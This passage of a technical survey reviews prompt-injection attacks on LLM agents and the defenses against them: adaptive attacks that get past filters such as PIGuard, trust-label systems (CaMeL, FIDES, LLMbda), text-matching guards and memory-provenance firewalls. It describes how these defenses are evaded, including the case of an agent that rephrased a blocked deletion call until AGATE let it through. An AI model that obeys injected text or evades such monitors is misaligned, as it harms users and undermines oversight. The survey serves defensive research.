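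Jia and colleagues first ran a generic attack without adapting it to either defense, but varied its requests instead of repeating the same one. On two benchmarks, its success rate rose to 0.80 and 0.88 against StruQ, and to 0.24 and 0.72 against SecAlign. Both defenses delete their special markers from incoming data so that an attacker can't forge a boundary between instructions and data. The adaptive attack instead used other symbols that the model represents in nearly the same way. Its success rate reached 1.00 on both benchmarks against StruQ, and 0.46 and 0.88 against SecAlign. These runs used only 50 cases on one benchmark and 25 on the other.

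Adapting an attack doesn't always make it stronger. When Jia and colleagues applied the same change to a handwritten attack, its success against SecAlign fell from 0.06 to 0.04 on one benchmark, possibly because the text had become too long for the model to follow.

The defense papers differed in how much they promised. *StruQ* (2024) reported that one automated search attack still succeeded 9% of the time on one model and 36% on another, and called for more work on such attacks. *SecAlign* (2024) presented its results as a hint that securing language models might be possible, even though securing image classifiers had proved so difficult. Independent figures for StruQ also vary. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) puts GCG's success rate against it at about 60%. Published success rates for this one family of attack against StruQ therefore include 4%, 60% and more than 80%, depending on the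 model, the attacker's goals and how carefully the attack was carried out.

Most of these attacks took expert work, but the need for expertise may no longer be much of an obstacle. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* (2025) had coding assistants such as Claude Code read the source code of the defenses DataSentinel, MELON and DRIFT. The assistants found the hidden prompts and the assumptions in the code, then wrote attacks in ordinary language to exploit them. This raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%. A defense that depends on a secret prompt is vulnerable if its code is public, because an attacker can have an assistant look for the prompt.

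### An attacker who sees only successes

Ma and colleagues designed AutoDojo for a much weaker attacker. This attacker can edit one place that the agent will read, such as a hotel review or a bill, but can't see the agent, the defense or the user's request. They learn only how many times an injection worked, as a thief could by counting the payments into an account. Since they don't know which request the agent will be working on, the same injection has to work for several.

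AutoDojo starts from published attacks and allows six rounds for each target. In each round, a language model reads a ranked list of earlier attempts, predicts what kind of defense might be active and writes one new injection. The main results cover ten defenses and five agent models on 389 cases from AgentDojo's bank, Slack and travel suites. Ma and colleagues left out the office suite because the agent completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in more than half of its cases.

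ASR rose most against PIGuard. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, it went from 0% under the stock attack to 28.0% under AutoDojo, and from 0% to 56.3% on the banking tasks alone. Two of the AutoDojo researchers also helped create PIGuard, so they were not testing a rival's defense. ASR rose from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, a language model that removes injected instructions, and from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI.

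In one of the bank cases, for example, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, but the attacker had tampered with the file containing it. PIGuard, which checks text sentence by sentence and deletes whatever looks like an injected instruction, removed nearly all of the stock attack. AutoDojo's version contained no obvious instruction and looked like an invoice with updated payment details, so PIGuard passed it unchanged and the agent paid the attacker. A filter that looks only at the text has little basis for telling this attack from a real invoice, which also includes payment instructions.

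Progent, which checks tool calls against a policy derived from the user's request, held up much better. Its ASR on GPT-4o-mini was 8.2% under the stock attack and 7.7% under AutoDojo, and its ASR under AutoDojo never exceeded 4.6% on the other four models. Utility on GPT-4o-mini fell only from 66.7% to 63.2%. CaMeL, in which one model writes a program from the user's request before any untrusted data comes in, had an ASR of zero on GPT-4o-mini, but its utility there was only 26.3%. Its ASR on the other models was at most 1.8%. DRIFT also restricts the agent to a plan but uses a language model to judge instructions as it goes, and its ASR rose from 2.6% to 6.4%.

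The adaptive attack did worse than the static one because AutoDojo has to return a newly written injection and may not reuse its starting texts. A real attacker would use whichever attack worked better, so Progent's ASR against such an attacker is at least 8.2%. It could be higher, because Ma and colleagues optimized the attacks while a cheaper model was writing Progent's policies, then measured the results with GPT-4o in that role. The attack also didn't specifically target the policy writer, a weakness covered in the section on policies.

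Progent's good utility did not carry over to AgentDyn, a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, its utility there was 6.7%, compared with 46.7% for the undefended agent, and the ASR under AutoDojo was 12.7%. When utility is this low, much of the agent's security comes from its failure to carry out tasks at all.

AutoDojo is cheap to run, and a larger budget or more information would not have changed its result against PIGuard much. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate was 26.0% after two rounds and 30.8% after twelve. It fell to 23.4% when the attacker also saw PIGuard's internal scores and the reasons for each failure. The attacker's language model apparently optimized for getting past the filter and wrote injections that the agent ignored. Knowing MELON's design did help the attacker, so extra knowledge seems to help only when the attacker uses it well. Ma and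 colleagues ran each setting once and gave no confidence intervals, so differences of a few points may be noise.

### How much the user leaves open

Ma and colleagues also sorted user requests by how much they leave to the content the agent reads. A fully specified request gives the action and all its details, such as changing the user's address to one written out in the request. A request with open parameters names the action but leaves some details to outside content. For example, "pay the bill in this file" doesn't say how much to pay or to whom. A request with an open action leaves both the action and its details to outside content, as when the user asks the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list.

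The table shows AutoDojo's ASR on GPT-4o-mini for each class.

| Defense | Fully specified | Parameters open | Action open |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| PIGuard | 17.3% | 31.1% | 54.2% |
| Protect AI | 3.9% | 18.5% | 45.8% |
| DataFilter | 20.5% | 38.2% | 54.2% |
| Progent | 3.1% | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| DRIFT | 3.9% | 8.0% | 4.2% |

With the filters, the ASR rises steeply as the user delegates more. If the user asks the agent to follow a to-do list, an attacker only has to add an item. The item doesn't have to override the user's request, because the user has already asked the agent to act on the list. The ASR does not rise in the same way with Progent and DRIFT. For many open-action requests, they allow only tools that read information, so they block the attacker's payment however the attacker words it, but they also block the payment the user wanted.

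The evidence for the action-open class is limited to 24 of the 389 cases, built from four user tasks, so PIGuard's 54.2% is 13 successes. AgentDyn has 114 such cases, and the same pattern appeared in two of its three suites. But in the third, which covers everyday errands, the undefended GPT-4o-mini agent was above 66% in every class.

Protect AI's overall ASR of 15.4% also depends on the mix of requests in the benchmark, where 6% of cases are action-open. If the three classes were equally common, the same results would average 22.7%. Ma and colleagues expect real users to leave details open more often than not, which would make the figures for fully specified requests the least relevant to everyday use.

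### More than one try

An attacker who can plant one email can usually plant many, so developers have begun to report how the attack success rate (ASR) grows with the number of attempts. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (the test results published with the model) reports a 0% ASR across 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

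The success of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) depended heavily on the setting. In a restricted coding environment, 200 attempts produced no success, VentureBeat reported from the model's system card. When the agent operated a graphical computer interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% after 200 attempts. With the safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

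For Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, the reported rates were 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If every attempt had the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 4.7%, this gives about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The reported figure is close to the predicted value for ten attempts but far below it for a hundred.

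The likely reason is that some cases are much harder to attack than others. Suppose the attacks can't work at all in 37% of cases, and work 7.5% of the time in the other 63%. The formula then gives a success rate of 4.7% for one attempt (0.63 × 7.5%), 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred, which almost exactly matches the reported rates. Other mixtures would fit too, and a different kind of attack might work on the 37%. But a single-attempt rate is a poor summary, because an ASR of 4.7% could mean that every case breaks eventually or that 95.3% of cases never do.

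The same reasoning gives a limit for Opus 5. If attackers learn nothing from one attempt to the next, a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts can't rise above about 13% after 100, and it will be lower if some cases are harder than others. But attackers do learn, and the limit doesn't apply to an adaptive attacker, who studies failed attempts and changes approach.

Results also don't transfer easily between products. In August 2026, Willison's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* described an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on Anthropic's coding agent. The attack worked because the agent did not notice that a routine step would run code from a file it had downloaded. Rehberger reported an 80% success rate against the default mode, which Anthropic relies on to protect users from prompt injection. The browser result may be accurate, but it did not indicate how the coding agent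 would fare against this attack. Comparisons over time also need care, because Anthropic measured Claude Sonnet 5's improvement partly on a new benchmark.

### Is the worst case a fair test?

Defenders can reply that few real attackers can make hundreds of queries, see the defense's internal scores and get help from several leading AI laboratories. Ma and colleagues argue similarly that the results of Nasr and colleagues show whether an attacker can break a defense in principle, while a company also wants to know what an ordinary criminal could do. Both tests also let the attacker keep trying without interference, although a company that noticed fifty suspicious emails from one sender might block the rest.

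Layers that stop low-effort attacks are also useful. Nasr and colleagues describe filters as a useful but limited part of a broader defense. In one of their contest tasks, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4% on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the share rose from 1.9% to 2.4% on a version of GPT-5. The safeguards on Opus 4.6 prevented about a quarter of the breaches that would otherwise have occurred within 200 attempts. This helps if most attackers give up early or send the same message to everyone.

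The black-box results weaken this reply but don't refute it. AutoDojo's attacker has no inside knowledge and needs only a few rounds, yet it raised the attack success rate against PIGuard from zero to 28.0%. In jailbreak tests by AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, fixed tricks such as ciphers and role-play worked at most 0.2% of the time on leading models, despite roughly 50,000 attempts on each. Almost all of the confirmed breaks came from attacks in which a model rewrote its prompt after each refusal, usually within the first one or two rewrites. Adapting now takes so little effort that it makes little sense to assume only well-resourced attackers will do it.

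The weaker attacker, however, succeeded much less often against recent models. PIGuard's 28.0% was on GPT-4o-mini, an old model, and the same attack reached only 5.1% on GPT-5.4-mini and 0.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Without a defense, the rates on those two recent models were 8.7% and 1.8%, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. A company that uses a recent model and faces only this kind of attacker has a much smaller problem than the 90% figures suggest.

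Whether the extra layer is worth having then depends on how much utility it sacrifices. On DeepSeek-v4-Flash, PIGuard reduced AutoDojo's attack success rate from 16.5% to 10.5%, but utility fell from 89.5% to 45.6%. Progent reduced the attack success rate to 4.6% and kept utility at 78.9%. Because PIGuard loses about half of the agent's utility and still lets through most of the adaptive attacks that would otherwise succeed, it is hard to justify as a low-overhead first layer, even if nobody ever mounts the worst-case attack.

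## The assumption that trust labels are correct

In AutoDojo's tests, Progent and CaMeL held up better than the filters, largely because their checks don't depend on an injection's wording. CaMeL checks where data came from. If an email came from a stranger, a monitor can stop its contents from determining who receives a payment, however innocent the text looks. An attacker then gains much more from data that carries the wrong trust label than from better wording.

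### Labels, joins and checks

This technique is called information-flow control, and Dorothy Denning developed its standard mathematical form in 1976. Every piece of data has a label. When the system combines data, it computes a label for the result. Before a sensitive tool call, it checks the labels against a policy.

Labels usually record two properties, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) defines in their simplest form. Integrity is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), depending on whether an outsider could have influenced the data. Confidentiality is either public (L, for low) or secret (H, for high). The labels have an order, T ⊑ U and L ⊑ H, where ⊑ means "may flow to". Trusted data may go where untrusted data is acceptable, but not the reverse. The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the least restrictive label that covers both:

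T ⊔ U = U and L ⊔ H = H

A set of labels with such an order, in which any two labels have a join, is (for this purpose) a lattice. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, also describe a finer version, in which the label lists the people who may read the data and the people who may have written it. Only someone allowed to read both x and y may read a text made from them, but anyone who wrote either may have influenced it:

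readers(x ⊔ y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(x ⊔ y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize an email from Ana, a customer, and send the summary to the user's manager, whose address the user typed. The address is trusted, and the body of Ana's email is untrusted. The policy lets the "send email" tool run only if the decision to call it and the recipient's address are both trusted, but it allows the outgoing email's body to be untrusted.

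An ordinary agent reads the request and the email into the same context, which then has the label T ⊔ U = U. Everything the model writes next, including the manager's address, takes that label, so the monitor blocks a correct call. To get the call through, the agent has to keep Ana's email out of the context in which it chooses tools. A separate model can write the summary, which the agent can attach without reading. The call then has a trusted address and an untrusted body, and the monitor allows it. If the agent takes the recipient from an attacker's address in the email, the address is untrusted and the monitor blocks the call.

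Whether the summary may go to the manager also depends on who may read the emails it draws on. If Ana copied in the manager, her email's readers are Ana, the user and the manager, so the summary may go to the manager. If the summary also draws on a private email from Ben to the user, the user is the summary's only permitted reader, and a monitor that enforces confidentiality blocks the call.

### CaMeL and FIDES

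CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, completely separates planning from reading untrusted data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), which adds checks on whole plans to the design, describes CaMeL's three parts. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted data and extracts values such as a name or a date. An interpreter runs the program, makes the tool calls and records the sources and permitted readers of every value. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the arguments and their records, then allows or denies the call.

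An injection in Ana's email can therefore reach only the quarantined model, where it can change a value but can't add a step to the program. The labels are meant to handle the changed value, but CaMeL doesn't guarantee that it is correct, so the summary may still be false. CaMeL also treats the user's request and the output of some tools as trusted, and its designers have published no proof that the interpreter tracks labels correctly.

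FIDES, the design by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, keeps the usual loop in which the model chooses one tool call at a time. When a tool returns data that would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about the data. It can also read the data itself, but then the context takes on the data's label. If the quarantined model may answer only yes or no, a policy can accept the untrusted answer on the grounds that an attacker controls just one bit.

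Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, which means that if the same sequence of steps runs from two starting states that differ only in their secrets, the public data ends up the same. But the secrets may influence which steps the agent takes, so someone who sees the order of its tool calls can learn something about the secrets. The proof also doesn't cover leaks through timing.

With GPT-4o and AgentDojo's strongest built-in attack, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off. With the checks on, Costa and colleagues counted no successes against either agent. AgentDojo's scoring still showed 3 against FIDES, but they discounted such cases after reading them, because the monitor had blocked the call, the policy allowed the action, or the attack had changed only some text.

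The table gives the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| AgentDojo suite | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four suites, FIDES completes about 50% of tasks, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent and 42% for the ordinary agent with checks. Part of the loss comes from GPT-4o handling variables badly, and using a stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's completion rate on the travel suite to 68%. Much of the rest is by design, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

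### Who assigns the first label

The join rule can compute the label of a summary only if the email it summarizes already has one. A system can't reliably tell from a text who wrote it, and one that judged trustworthiness from the wording would be a filter again, so somebody has to declare where each kind of data comes from. Labeling every piece of data the agent takes in is the first of three steps in Microsoft's account of information-flow control. In practice, the job falls mostly to tool developers. GitHub's tool server, for example, has a separate labeling function for each kind of output, according to its documentation on pkg.go.dev.

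In their AgentDojo tests of FIDES, Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. No company can label its data this way, because it doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. This labeling ensured that no attack arrived under a trusted label, so the result of zero successful attacks shows how FIDES performs when labels are correct. The tests didn't measure how often a company would label its data correctly.

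Even these labels look doubtful outside the benchmark. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to change the password if it finds a suspicious transaction. No attack in the benchmark used transaction amounts, so they counted as trusted. The agent judged a large amount suspicious and changed the password, which the policy allowed. At a real bank, whoever sends the user money chooses the amount as well as the subject line, so a stranger could influence that decision through data marked as trusted.

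Text that a user pastes in is a more common problem. CaMeL and FIDES both treat the user's message as trusted by default. If the user pastes a stranger's email into the chat and writes "deal with this", any injection in it becomes part of the request, and CaMeL's privileged model reads it before writing the plan. FIDES also labels the user's message as public by default, so the agent may send a pasted contract to anyone. FIDES allows other labels for user messages, but the chat software would have to distinguish what the user typed from what came from elsewhere.

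A calendar is hard to label because it belongs to the user but other people can write in it. If it accepts invitations from anyone, a developer who labels the calendar tool's output as trusted because the calendar is the user's own also labels strangers' meeting descriptions as trusted. Labeling the whole calendar as untrusted is safe, but then reading today's meetings can stop the agent from sending an email. The accurate solution is to label each entry according to who created it, if the calendar service provides that information.

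Documents with several authors have the same difficulty, and finer labels solve only part of it. Under the writer rule, a single edit by an outside contractor makes the contractor one of the document's writers, so a policy that accepts only employees' text rejects the whole document. Labeling each paragraph separately would let the policy accept the paragraphs the contractor didn't edit. But when an employee copies in a paragraph from a website, the editing software records the employee as its writer, even though the employee only inserted text that someone else composed.

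Some data has no label, and FIDES assigns it a default. Microsoft (2026) has released FIDES as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's documentation, a content item without a label counts as trusted and public, which suits text written by the developer, while output from a tool that declares no label counts as untrusted and public. Microsoft describes the second default as failing closed, which is true for integrity, but it fails open for confidentiality. If a developer forgets to label a tool that reads private files, the limit on what the agent may post publicly won't block the files' contents, because FIDES treats them as public by default.

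Developers can also override the join rule by declaring the integrity of a tool's output. Microsoft recommends this for tools that bring in new data. But if a developer declares a translation tool's output trusted, the translation of a stranger's untrusted email will be labeled trusted.

Costa and colleagues mention that labels can also be made more permissive by upgrading a document from untrusted to trusted after an injection detector has passed it. They warn that this can weaken the guarantee. The loss could be large, because adaptive attacks often get past such detectors, and every injection that did so would be labeled trusted.

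### Labels that disappear during the computation

A trust label that starts out correct can still get lost while the agent works. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) show two ways this happens in CaMeL in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*. The first involves a branch that the program doesn't take.

Let s be a secret that is either true or false, such as whether an account balance is above a threshold. CaMeL blocks a program that sends an email directly inside "if s". But the program can use two other variables, r and t, which start out true and public. CaMeL raises a variable's label only when it runs an assignment to that variable.

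| Step | If s is true | If s is false |
|---|---|---|
| If s, set t to false | t becomes false and secret | skipped; t stays true and public |
| If t, set r to false | skipped; r stays true and public | r becomes false and public |
| If r, send an email | the agent sends the email | no email |

Either way, r ends up equal to s and labeled public. The monitor treats the email as depending only on public data and allows it, and the recipient learns s from whether it arrives. The mistake is in the second row. When s is true, r staying unchanged reveals the secret, but a monitor that reacts only to what the program does can't detect this.

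The standard repair halts the program as soon as it tries to change a public variable inside a branch that depends on a secret. Here the program would halt at the first step if s is true. An observer can still work out s from the halt, but most guarantees of this kind tolerate such a leak because one run reveals so little.

CaMeL's retry loop turns this small leak into a large one. When a plan fails, ordinary Python code outside the interpreter starts another attempt without the old labels. Whether the policy blocked the previous attempt may depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal a yes-or-no answer about that secret, and the loop allows many attempts. 20 such answers are enough to identify a balance between 0 and 1,000,000, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. CaMeL censors the error messages that pass between attempts, which may help but has no formal guarantee.

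Both leaks require a program with a particular structure, and an attacker who can't reach the planner has no direct way to get one written. They become a practical concern once injected text reaches the planner, for instance because the user pasted it in. A third flaw, which Garby and colleagues mention only in a footnote, can arise in ordinary programs. CaMeL treats an untrusted value as trusted once the program inserts it into a piece of text, which plans routinely do, for example to compose a message.

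FIDES also has two deliberate gaps. It doesn't track secrets through the agent's choice of steps, and it lets a policy accept untrusted answers from a short list. An attacker who controls a choice among n options controls at most log₂ n bits, so a choice among four categories gives the attacker at most two bits. Costa and colleagues argue that closing the first gap would make agents nearly useless, because after reading anything secret an agent could hardly call any tool with a publicly visible effect. Garby and colleagues accept that each choice is defensible, but object that nobody looking at a particular run can tell whether an accepted value was a harmless exception or a leak.

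Leaks through an agent's choices are realistic. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which someone asks an agent to clean up a shared page that mixes real private facts with invented ones. The agent refuses to delete the real facts, and so reveals which ones they are without writing anything down. On live Gmail and Notion accounts, the attack extracted 34.7% of the private items from an agent with a model-side privacy check. That agent did not use FIDES, but explicit secrecy would not rule out this kind of leak, because the agent's choice of deletions reveals the secret.

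### A proof about every program

Garby and colleagues propose LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label and every operation passes it on, including operations on the conversation with the model. They prove a noninterference theorem for it, which is stronger than explicit secrecy because it also covers how data affects which steps the program takes. In a program that never relabels data, changing the untrusted inputs can't change any output labeled trusted, and changing the secrets can't change any output labeled public. The theorem covers programs that a model writes while the agent is running, and the proof checker Lean has verified it.

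Since language models are random, the theorem compares probabilities. Take two runs whose inputs differ only in secrets. Let Δ be half the sum of the differences between the probabilities of their publicly visible results, and let d₁ and d₂ be the probabilities that each run never finishes, which includes runs that a policy check halts. Then

Δ ≤ (d₁ + d₂)/2

If both runs always finish, everything an observer could see has the same probability in each, so the observer learns nothing. If each run fails to finish 2% of the time, Δ is at most 0.02.

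In LLMbda, the retry loop must also obey the label rules. A failed attempt on real data would taint every later attempt, so Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, practices on made-up data first. It then writes a final plan and runs it on the real account.

Randori can also endorse data, which means relabeling untrusted data as trusted. Without this, it could never pay a bill it reads from a file. The planner decides what to endorse when it writes the plan, before the agent has read any outside data. A second theorem shows that endorsement can't be used to leak secrets, but the integrity guarantee no longer covers data that the plan endorses.

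### CaMeL with its checks off and on

Garby and colleagues tested Randori on AgentDojo's banking suite, which pairs 16 user tasks with 9 attacks, and re-ran CaMeL on the same suite. They ran each case three times, although some of the CaMeL runs did not complete.

| Model | Agent | Utility without attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | CaMeL, checks off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | CaMeL, checks on | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
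| GPT-5.2 | Randori | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | CaMeL, checks off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | CaMeL, checks on | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Randori | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Randori, no endorsement | 54.2% | 0 of 432 |

Even with its label checks off, CaMeL let through only 5 of 622 attacks. Most of its protection in this test therefore came from writing the plan before reading any outside data. In 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs, the attack needs a tool or file that the plan for the user's task would never use. The label checks stopped the remaining successful attacks but reduced utility by nearly half.

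That is a poor trade-off against these attacks, but they are AgentDojo's standard ones. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would concentrate on changing values inside a plan, which is where the labels matter. The other 47 pairs are closer to that situation, but Garby and colleagues calculate that a perfect score on 47 pairs is compatible with a true resistance rate as low as 92.4%.

The utility figures are also uncertain, because 16 tasks give margins of error of about 20 points or more in either direction. Still, CaMeL's utility fell sharply on both models. Utility also fell on AgentDojo's Slack suite, where another defense, TypeGuard, completed 15 of 21 tasks without its policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7.

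Randori resisted all but two of 1,296 attacked runs across three models, the third being Qwen3.7-plus. Both successful attacks involved the same user task and the same attack. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The file was correctly labeled "untrusted", but the plan endorsed its contents because the task was impossible otherwise, and the agent paid the attacker. With endorsement switched off, the monitor blocks this attack, but it also blocks every legitimate bill that arrives in a file.

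Garby and colleagues consider this the limit of what information-flow control can do, and they note that CaMeL's designers encountered the same case and placed it outside their threat model. AutoDojo also beat the filters on this kind of task, where the user tells the agent to take payment details from a document. A label records that the document came from outside, but it can't show whether the user meant to rely on it.

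The theorem also requires the people who write the tools to label their sources correctly and put a check in front of every sensitive action. Its model of the world treats all data sources as part of the program, whereas a real agent deals with outside services that change on their own. The proof therefore rules out the mistakes that Garby and colleagues found inside CaMeL's interpreter, but it does not cover the pasted email or the mislabeled calendar.

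### Matching text instead of tracking it

CaMeL, FIDES and LLMbda all require developers to build the agent around the labels. They also tend to label too much data as untrusted. In Microsoft's toolkit, once untrusted text enters the context, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer removes the text, which Microsoft lists as a limitation. A less intrusive approach is to leave the agent unchanged and look for copied text in its tool calls.

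*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) stores fingerprints of overlapping 12-character pieces of the text an agent reads, together with their source. Before the agent sends anything across a protected boundary, AGATE compares the outgoing fields with the stored fingerprints. A match identifies the text's source, and a policy determines whether text from that source may go to that destination. A separate check determines whether anyone authorized the call. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues connected AGATE to three existing agent programs without changing the programs' code.

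The label now depends on AGATE recognizing copied text, which it failed to do in one of Zhang and colleagues' tests. The agent's task was to clean up a mailbox, and it was allowed to delete messages permanently only if the user had given standing approval. An attacker had planted a false approval in the agent's stored notes. AGATE recognized copied material in a tool call and denied the call. The agent then rewrote the parameters, AGATE found no match, and the call to the deletion tool went through. The tool was simulated, so no messages were lost, and this is a single recorded case rather than a failure rate. But language models often rephrase text, and a paraphrase may not share any run of 12 characters with the original. AGATE's design includes decoding disguised text before the comparison, but the tested version didn't do this, and decoding would not have helped it recognize a paraphrase.

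Text matching also blocks legitimate work, because office agents copy a lot of text. Zhang and colleagues ran 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, and AGATE's data check denied at least one call in 6 of them. The agent may still complete the task another way after a denial. Some earlier false alarms came from fields that only described a call and sent nothing, and these stopped once AGATE ignored such fields. The remaining false alarms are harder to fix, because a match shows that a sentence in an outgoing report came from a certain file, but not whether the user wanted it there. Matching shorter pieces of text would catch more rewritten text but also block more ordinary quotation, and matching longer pieces would do the opposite.

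## The assumption that stored records are intact

In AGATE's mailbox test, the attacker's false approval was in the agent's stored notes. A correct label on an incoming email helps later only if the system keeps that label with anything the agent stores from the email. Records of what the user has approved must also stay unchanged, because a monitor that relies on them has no other evidence of what the user wanted.

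### How a web page's suggestion becomes a user's habit

A language model retains nothing between sessions, so developers give agents a memory, a store of short notes. After a task, a model called the memory writer condenses the session into a few notes, such as "the user prefers aisle seats". When a later task begins, the agent's software searches the store and copies the relevant notes into the model's context.

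When an agent condenses a session into memory, it often leaves out the source of a statement. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, describe an agent that reads a web page where an attacker recommends a workflow for setting up monitors. The memory writer records it as the user's own workflow. When the user asks for help with a monitor in a later session, the agent finds the note and starts the attacker's workflow because it looks like the user's established practice. The attacker does nothing in that second session, and the note contains no suspicious wording for a filter to find. Xu and colleagues call this memory provenance laundering.

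Many memory systems record claims as if they had more authority than their source. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, built 350 pairs of conversation histories. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim, but in one the user had stated it, and in the other it came from a source that could not authorize the later action, such as a third party's report. They tested seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most of them adapted from widely used products, with seven language models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the memory writer made this error with some of the unauthorized claims. The remaining combination avoided it only by recording none of those claims.

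On average, the memory writers upgraded 17.8% of the unauthorized claims, recorded 8.2% with their source, and left out the rest. Zhan, Guo and colleagues then gave agents notes with the source removed. The agents took the relevant action in 50.3% of cases where it was forbidden and 49.4% of cases where the user had authorized it, so they effectively could not tell the two apart.

This assumption can fail without an attacker. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) describes agents whose own memory updates created permissions that nobody had given. Inspecting a stored memory afterwards doesn't help much because, as *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out, its wording can't restore a source that the memory writer discarded. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that the system has to record a memory's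 true origin outside the attacker's reach and base the memory's authority on that origin.

### A record the memory writer can't change

Xu and colleagues' defense, the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF), does this by storing each memory as a record with six fields:

m = (c, s, τ, h, r, e)

The table shows what the record for the monitor note might contain.

| Field | Meaning | Monitor note |
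|---|---|---|
| c | text of the note | use this workflow for monitors |
| s | source | a web page |
| τ | trust level | external |
| h | what has happened to the data | read from the web, then summarized |
| r | risk labels | may have an outside effect |
| e | derived from external data? | yes |

The memory writer supplies only the text, c. The platform, meaning the ordinary software that runs the agent, fills in the other five fields from its own logs. If an attacker gets the memory writer to add "the user confirmed this", the trust level stays the same.

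PPMF has six trust levels:

unknown < external < trusted tool < user history < user-confirmed < system

One note can combine several sources, so PPMF applies its main rule to each claim in the note separately. A claim q has no more authority than the least trusted observation o that supports it:

authority(q) ≤ minimum of authority(o) over all o that support q

Suppose a note says that the user pays rent on the first of the month to a certain account. If the date came from the user and the account number came from an email, the date has the authority of user history, but the account number has only external authority. A claim can have more authority than its source gives it only if the platform has recorded an event that raises its authority, such as a confirmation, and that event covers the same user, target, risk class and scope.

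The rule resembles the join in information-flow control, but PPMF applies it to memories that outlast the session. The rule also covers tools that pass on other people's text. If a trusted tool reads a web page, PPMF gives the tool's output the web page's trust level. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) reports that attack success returned to 100% when an attacker sent false information through a trusted tool, and fell to zero only if the information kept the trust level of its original source.

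Before each tool call, a gate compares the authority of the supporting memories with the risk of the action.

| Risk class | Examples | Minimum trust level |
|---|---|---|
| Read | search, inspect a page | external |
| Navigate | open a saved workflow | user history |
| Effect | send an email, delete a file | user-confirmed |
| Purchase | pay, book | user-confirmed |
| Credential | change a password | user-confirmed |

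The gate must also identify which memories support a call. If the call cites memories, the gate uses those. Otherwise it compares the call's target, such as an account or a file, with the targets stored with the memories. If several memories match, it uses the least trusted one. If the match is partial or missing, it uses every memory the agent retrieved. A confirmed note about one account therefore can't authorize a payment to another.

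Xu and colleagues state the guarantee as a proposition. Suppose the platform maintains the provenance fields, nobody can alter or remove recorded confirmations, and fixed code rather than a model matches memories to calls. Then a claim whose least trusted source is below the level required for a call can't authorize that call, unless the platform has recorded a matching event that raises the claim's authority. The proof is that the memory writer can't raise a trust level, the matching step either finds the relevant memories or leads to a denial, and the gate uses the lowest level it finds. An outside web page therefore can't authorize a payment by itself. The proof's last sentence also requires the risk labels to be correct, a condition the proposition doesn't list.

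### Results with intact records

Xu and colleagues first tested PPMF on two sets of scenarios, each with 30 malicious and 12 benign cases. In each case, one task creates the memory and a second task may use it for a high-risk action. The table gives results for memories written by the model Qwen2.5-14B. Benign success is the share of confirmed, legitimate high-risk actions that went through.

| Defense | Synthetic: ASR | Synthetic: benign success | "Adaptive": ASR | "Adaptive": benign success |
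|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.933 | 1.000 | 0.933 | 1.000 |
| Prompt filter | 0.933 | 1.000 | 0.933 | 1.000 |
| Content filter | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.933 | 1.000 |
| Gate alone | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| PPMF | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

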